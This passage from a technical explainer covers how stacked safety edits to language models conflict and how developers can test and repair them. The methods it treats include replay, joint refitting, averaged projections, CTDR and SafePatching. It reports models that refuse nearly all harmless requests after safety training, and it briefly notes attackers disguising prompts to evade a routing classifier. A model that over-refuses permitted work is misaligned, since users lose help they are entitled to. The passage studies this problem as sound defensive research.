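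| Collapse | A's prompts that fail | 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| | General benchmark | 70 | 69 | 67 | 58 | 31 | 25 |

The damage that edit B does to edit A shrinks each round when the edits settle and stays the same when they cycle. A developer can't tell a cycle from very slow settling after only a few rounds, and would also have to look at the size of the weight changes.

In a silent conflict, the problem appears only in A's row, which doesn't show whether the edits are incompatible or the developer merely applied them badly. Reapplying A and then retesting the others is an easy first check. If the damage shrinks with each round, the edits can probably coexist.

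When the model collapses, its score on the general benchmark falls to 25 percent, the level of guessing between four options. A's own row ends with its best result, because the collapsed model produces gibberish, which is never harmful. The forgetting score that Xu and colleagues use doesn't reward collapse. It compares the edited model with one that never learned the deleted texts, and it penalises doing much worse than that reference as well as doing better. Gradient ascent therefore scored zero for forgetting after it had destroyed the model.

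### What the testing costs

Each update requires one test for each edit in the stack, plus the general tests. Building a stack of 50 edits therefore takes $1 + 2 + \dots + 50 = 1{,}275$ edit tests and no extra training. If every edit test used 404 prompts with three responses each, as in the safety test by Meng and colleagues, the edit tests after the fiftieth update would require 60,600 responses.

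Testing the edits in pairs takes far more work than testing the real stack. Fifty edits form $50 \times 49 = 2{,}450$ ordered pairs, and each pair requires training the second edit on top of the first. A fifty-first edit would add 100 more pairs, compared with 51 tests on the real stack. Even if every pair passed, the edits might still be incompatible as a full stack.

If even $n$ tests are too many for each small update, the developer can run a sample of prompts from every test and save the full set for releases. Measures such as subspace overlap could help decide which tests to run first, but they are not a good reason to drop a test, because Sharma and colleagues found strong side effects between some categories that barely overlapped.

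## Repairing a stack whose edits conflict

When older edits start to fail, the easiest remedies are to mix old examples into the next round of training or to fit all the edits together again from the original model. These can fully repair the stack only if some weight setting satisfies every edit and earlier training missed it. If a joint fit keeps failing, there is probably no such setting, and someone has to choose which requirements to break and by how much.

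### Replaying old edits

Replay means adding examples from earlier edits to the training data for a new one. Without replay, safety tends to erode. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Mistral and Llama models became easier to attack than their base versions after a series of ordinary fine-tuning tasks. This happened across six task orders, and much of the variation depended on which task came last.

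The developer can train the model to give safe responses to the replayed prompts, or to reproduce the base model's output probabilities on them. The paper warns that these methods may lead to different safety outcomes. One likely reason is that a base model already answers some harmful prompts, and copying its outputs preserves those failures. Too much safety replay can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

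If the edits are compatible, any share of replay should eventually work, because some weights bring the error on old and new examples to zero together. If they conflict, the share determines the compromise. Suppose an old edit requires $x \le 0$, a new one requires $x \ge 1$, and a fraction $p$ of the training data comes from the old edit. Training then minimises

$$p\,x^2 + (1-p)(1-x)^2,$$

which is smallest at $x = 1 - p$. Ten percent replay leaves the old edit violated by 0.9, and 50 percent leaves both violated by 0.5. A developer who picks a replay share for convenience has therefore also decided how much each edit counts.

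Replay doesn't always help the old edit. In the prefix experiments by Arif and colleagues, making toxicity examples half of the bias training data didn't lower the toxic rate. It did reduce the score for explicitly gendered language from 0.09 to 0.03, and it made the text generated from the toxicity prompts more fluent.

When replay is a fixed share of the training data, each old edit's portion also shrinks as the stack grows. With 49 old edits and 50 percent replay, each old edit gets about 1 percent of the training data. The developer can give more of the replay data to edits whose test results have worsened, but this requires running the tests before each update.

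### Refitting from the original model

A joint refit discards the edited weights and trains the original model on every edit's data together. This removes the effects of edit order and any damage from earlier updates. For direct weight edits, the batch-equivalent rule gives the same result without repeating the old edits, at least within a single layer.

Other kinds of edit need the old training data, and each refit takes more training as the stack grows. Building a stack of 50 edits takes 50 edits' worth of training if the developer applies each one once, but 1,275 if every update refits all the edits so far. Refitting after every tenth edit adds only 150 to the original 50, which seems a sensible default for a stack that is still growing.

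A refit is impossible if the old data is gone. If a refit still fails after longer training and with more editable layers, the developer should treat the conflict as real.

### Averaging the edits instead of taking turns

Repeated passes over incompatible edits end in a cycle that need not be a good compromise. Averaged projections, which mathematicians call simultaneous projections, avoid the cycle by computing every edit from the same starting weights:

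$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \lambda\left(\sum_i \omega_i P_i(w) - w\right).$$

Here $P_i(w)$ is the nearest point to $w$ that satisfies edit $i$, and the importance weights $\omega_i$ are positive and add up to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the new model weights are the importance-weighted average of the projections.

The vector $w - P_i(w)$ is the gradient of half the squared distance to edit $i$'s constraint set, so each averaged move is a gradient descent step on the weighted sum of squared violations. Censor and Zaknoon attribute the convergence theorem to Combettes (1994). The theorem requires convex constraint sets, at least one of them bounded, and values of $\lambda$ bounded away from 0 and 2. *On The Behavior of Subgradient Projections Methods for Convex Feasibility Problems* (2008) describes this convergence as a clear advantage over methods that handle the constraints one at a time.

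For the three edits whose constraint lines form an equilateral triangle with side 1, averaging converges to the centre. The centre is 0.289 from every side, so the total squared violation is $3 \times 0.289^2 = 0.25$, compared with 0.417 at each point of the cycle. With $\lambda = 1$, each round of averaging halves the distance to the centre. Applying the edits in turn also uses three projections per round but divides the distance to the cycle by eight, so averaging converges more slowly.

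For a neural network, the developer would train a separate copy of the current model for each edit, average the copies' weights, and start the next round from the average. The copies can train in parallel, but each needs its own memory.

One round of averaging is rarely enough, even for compatible edits. For example, projecting the point (4, 3) onto the edits $w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 = w_2$ gives (4, 0) and (3.5, 3.5), which average to (3.75, 1.75). This reduces the violation of $w_2 = 0$ from 3 to 1.75 but doubles the violation of $w_1 = w_2$ from 0.71 to 1.41. When Arif and colleagues averaged separately trained toxicity and bias prefixes once, with no further training, the toxic rate was 100 percent, the same as with no prefix.

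The 2011 paper by Baillon and colleagues, which proved that cycles minimise no general function, also gives a method that does minimise one. The method keeps a separate copy of the weights for each edit. In every round, it updates each edit's copy by averaging the other edits' copies and projecting the result onto that edit's constraint set. If one of the sets is bounded, the copies converge to points that minimise the sum of squared distances between all pairs, and their average is a least-squares compromise. In the triangle, the three copies converge to the midpoints of the sides.

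### Weights, tolerances and priorities

Minimising the total squared violation selects the centre of the triangle, which violates all three edits. This happens because squaring makes one large violation count for more than several small ones. At a corner, two edits hold exactly and the third is violated by 0.866, for a total squared violation of 0.75. If the developer adds up the distances without squaring them, the corner and the centre tie, because the distances to the three sides of an equilateral triangle add up to 0.866 at every point inside it.

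Which compromise is better depends on how much harm a small violation does. A slightly less polite tone is harmless, but a refusal that fails on 1 percent of attempts is not, since someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. A model that nearly satisfies every safety requirement could therefore be broken on every subject by repeated attempts.

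Importance weights shift the compromise but can't make a requirement hold. If $x \ge 1$ counts 99 times as much as $x \le 0$, the least-squares answer is 0.99, which is still short of 1. With equal weights, near-duplicate edits outweigh a single conflicting one. In the earlier stack of 99 edits against one, the compromise is 0.01. If the 99 are variants of the same fix, the developer should probably weight behaviours rather than edits, which moves the compromise to 0.5.

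A tolerance replaces an exact requirement with a range. If each edit in the triangle may be off by up to 0.289, only the centre satisfies them all. At 0.3 a small region does, and ordinary repeated passes converge again. It is best to define the tolerance in terms of behaviour, such as the share of test prompts that may fail, and to set it before looking at the joint fit. A tolerance set afterwards will only describe what the model happened to achieve.

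Some requirements should never be relaxed. Censor and Zaknoon describe a method by Combettes and Bondon that divides constraints into hard and soft ones. In each round, it averages the projections onto the soft constraint sets and then projects the result onto the set where all the hard constraints hold. The limit satisfies every hard constraint and minimises the squared violation of the soft ones.

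If side 1 of the triangle is a hard constraint, the solution is the midpoint of that side. The other two edits are each violated by 0.433, for a total squared violation of 0.375. This is more than the centre's 0.25 but less than the 0.417 from repeated passes through the cycle, and the developer is guaranteed that one edit holds.

The method requires the hard constraints to be compatible, and it has to project onto the set of points that satisfy all of them. Censor and Zaknoon note that this projection can be difficult in practice. The nearest equivalent for a network is to end every round by training on all the hard edits together until their tests pass. Labelling every refusal as hard and helpfulness as soft would be a mistake, because the model could then satisfy the hard edits by refusing nearly everything.

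### Taking smaller steps

Averaging needs a copy of the model for every edit. A developer who wants to keep applying edits in turn can instead apply only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each one. In the triangle, the weights still cycle, but at distance

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{3(2-\varepsilon)}$$

from the centre, which shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$:

| Fraction of each edit applied | Distance of the cycle from the centre | Total squared violation | Passes to get 1,000 times closer to the cycle |
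|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.269 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.250 | 44 |

In 1983 Censor, Eggermont and Gordon proved that this works for any set of linear equations. In 2001 De Pierro conjectured that it works for convex sets in general, meaning that as the steps shrink, the cycle reached from a given starting point approaches a single least-squares point, if one exists.

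The reason to expect this is short. The moves in a cycle must add up to zero, since the weights return to where they started. Write $x_{i-1}$ for the weights just before edit $i$. Dividing the sum of the moves by $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\sum_i \left(P_i(x_{i-1}) - x_{i-1}\right) = 0.$$

As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the points of the cycle move closer together. If they approach a single point $x$, then $\sum_i (P_i(x) - x) = 0$, which is the condition for $x$ to minimise the sum of squared distances.

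In *Asymptotic behavior of compositions of under-relaxed nonexpansive operators*, Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2013) proved that the cycles can approach only least-squares points, as long as the cycles stay within a bounded region. Under this condition, the conjecture therefore holds whenever the least-squares point is unique, as it is in the triangle. They also proved the conjecture for any two convex sets in finite dimensions that have a least-squares point.

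In 2018, *A counterexample to De Pierro's conjecture* showed that the conjecture fails in general. The example uses three bounded convex sets in three dimensions. Two are parallel vertical segments, and the third is a solid whose edge zigzags between heights −1 and 1. The least-squares points, which all have the same total violation, form a vertical segment. As the steps get smaller, the cycle follows the zigzag and keeps swinging between the top and bottom of that segment, so it never approaches a single point.

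The 2013 theorem still applies to this example because the sets are bounded, so small steps lead to a compromise with nearly the lowest possible total violation. But a slight change in step size can lead to a very different compromise. Two compromises with equal totals may break different safety edits, so the developer has to check each row of test results as well as the total.

Small steps can also fail when the sets are unbounded. One example in the 2013 paper has three requirements: $w_2 = -2$, $w_2 = 1$, and $w_1w_2 \ge 1$ with both weights positive in the third. Full projections in that order settle into a cycle. If the developer applies half of each edit or less, there is no cycle, but the weights drift without limit. A cap on the total weight change prevents this drift.

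### Methods tried on language models

Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR), from Meng and colleagues, tries to stop a new defence from undoing an old one during training. It builds on their finding that a later defence often pushes the model's activations back along the direction in which the earlier one had moved them. For a prompt $x$ and layer $\ell$, let $a_\ell(x)$ be the earlier defence's shift along that direction and $b_\ell(x)$ the shift since then. CTDR adds this penalty to the new defence's training loss:

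$$\lambda \sum_\ell w_\ell\, \frac{\sum_x \max\left(0,\, -a_\ell(x)\,b_\ell(x)\right)^2}{\sum_x a_\ell(x)^2}.$$

The penalty is zero unless the two shifts have opposite signs, so the new defence can still reinforce the old one or change the activations in other directions. The weights $w_\ell$ are larger for layers where undoing the earlier shift raised the risk most.

Meng and colleagues tested CTDR on six of the conflicts from their study of activations:

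| Model | Defences, in order | Regression rate without CTDR | With CTDR | New defence's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | DPO, RMU | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5% |
| Llama 1B | DPO, NPO | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8% |
| Gemma 2B | DPO, NPO | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9% |
| Gemma 7B | CAT, NPO | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 7B | NPO, CAT | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5% |
| Qwen 7B | Unbias, CAT | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9% |

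The loss disappeared in all six cases, and the new defence kept at least 96.9 percent of its gain. This suggests that the requirements were compatible, or nearly so, and that ordinary training had missed the weights that satisfy both. CTDR is therefore a remedy for silent conflicts, and it has not yet been tested where no weights satisfy both requirements. If a new edit has to reverse an old one on some prompts, as a correction for over-refusal does, the penalty will hinder the new edit.

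The evidence is thin, covering six selected cases with one training run each and only two defences in sequence. Meng and colleagues compared CTDR with the unmodified sequence, so it is unclear whether replaying a few old examples would have done as well. The strongly negative rates are also hard to interpret, because a model can improve on the safety test by judging requests better or by refusing more of everything. Using CTDR on a long stack would require storing reference activations and adding a penalty for every earlier edit.

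SafePatching, an older method, handles two opposed requirements in a single update. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of a model on the same harmful questions and answers. One copy was trained to make the answers less likely, which improved safety. The other was trained to give them, which removed its tendency to refuse. Subtracting the original model's weights from each copy's weights gives two patches.

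SafePatching combines two patches, one to improve safety and one to reduce over-refusal. It keeps a random 30 percent of each, favours weights that matter for safety but not for over-refusal, and adds the patches to the model with separate multipliers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut the success rate of known attacks from 24 to 7.25 percent and refusals on one set of harmless questions from 4.67 to 2.33 percent. Plain averaging of the patches resulted in 13.5 percent attack success and 10 percent refusals. Fisher merging, which weights each parameter by an estimate of its importance, eliminated refusals of the harmless questions but let 72.5 percent of attacks through. Automatic weighting can therefore strongly favour one goal over the other even if nobody chose that trade-off.

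Zhao and colleagues also applied the method three times in sequence, for drugs and weapons, animal abuse, and misinformation. Each step used only the new category's data. Averaged over the three steps, the results were:

| Method | Harmful responses | Harmless questions refused | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.76% | 8% | 6.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.10% | 27.07% | 2.65 |
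| NPO | 0% | 99.47% | 2.88 |
| SafePatching | 8.38% | 4.33% | 5.99 |

NPO's perfect safety score came from a model that refused almost everything. The model edited with SafePatching gave more harmful responses but remained usable. These averages don't show whether the drugs and weapons edit weakened after the later ones, and three steps on a 2023 model are weak evidence of how a stack of 50 would behave.

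### Keeping edits apart

Developers can also stop the edits from sharing weights. Learned prefixes leave the model's weights frozen, so removing a bad patch restores the old model exactly. They also add few parameters and little delay. In one toxicity test by Arif and colleagues, a prefix did nearly as well as a low-rank adapter with 200 times as many parameters, and it slowed the model by 2.5 percent, compared with 24 percent for the adapter.

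But prefixes still interfere when they all apply to every prompt. Arif and colleagues froze the toxicity prefix, used replay to train a separate one against bias, and placed both in front of the prompt. The toxic rate rose from 43 to 83 percent, compared with 58 percent when they trained a single shared prefix on both aims in turn. The frozen prefix had not changed, but the model now processed it together with another one. This result fits poorly with their conclusion that simple concatenation combines patches.

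To prevent this kind of interference, each edit has to apply only to the inputs it concerns. If a rule first sorts questions into permitted and forbidden, the model can set the refusal strength $x$ to 0 for permitted questions and 1 for forbidden ones, so the constraints $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 1$ no longer conflict. The steering experiment by Yang, Liu and colleagues worked this way.

The sorting rule is now the difficult part. Suppose that 1 percent of a million prompts are forbidden, and that the rule misses 5 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The model then answers 500 forbidden prompts and refuses 9,900 permitted ones, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes. A stricter threshold would let fewer forbidden prompts through but refuse more permitted ones, which is the original trade-off in another form. Attackers can also disguise a request so that the rule sends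 it to the wrong edit, and some prompts fall under several edits. Storing facts as text outside the model has a similar weakness, because it depends on finding the right text.

Moving the conflict into a classifier can still be worthwhile. The classifier is much smaller than the model, so the developer can refit it from scratch on the examples from every edit after each update, and anyone can inspect which edit it selected for a given prompt. It can't help when two edits require different answers to the same prompt, unless it has other information to tell the cases apart, such as whether the user is a verified professional.

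### When to stop repairing

Further passes through the edits are pointless once the size of the weight changes shows that no weights within the largest change the developer would accept can satisfy every edit. In a deep network this is only a strong hint, so the developer should also try fitting all the edits jointly from several starting points. If those attempts fail too, the developer can look for a smallest group of edits that can't all be satisfied at once.

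Removing any one edit from the conflicting group would make the rest compatible, so the mathematics can't determine which one to remove. That choice depends on how much harm each violation would cause. The people responsible for the policy should decide, since the choice may mean permitting something the company had promised to prevent.

Rewriting a requirement is often better than dropping it. "Refuse questions about poisons" conflicts with "answer questions about treating poisoning", but "refuse instructions for making poisons" probably doesn't. If both requirements are already worded precisely, loosening a threshold may be enough. For linear constraints, a certificate of infeasibility shows how much loosening is needed.

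An edit can also become unnecessary if a newer base model no longer has the fault that the edit corrected. The developer can build the stack without that edit and run its tests, including the paraphrases. If they pass, leaving the edit out removes one constraint with no downside.

Consolidation means training a new model with all the surviving requirements included. It makes sense when a joint refit passes tests that the existing stack fails, when general ability or over-refusal is noticeably worse than the original baseline, or when protecting old edits takes more work than training the new model. Arif and colleagues likewise present their patches as a bridge between major releases.

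Retraining can also resolve conflicts that no edit to a few late layers could. If the model represents two prompts almost identically, those layers need very large weight changes to give them different answers. A full training run can teach the earlier layers to tell the prompts apart. Retraining can't reconcile requirements that contradict each other on the same prompt, so the developer should resolve those contradictions first.
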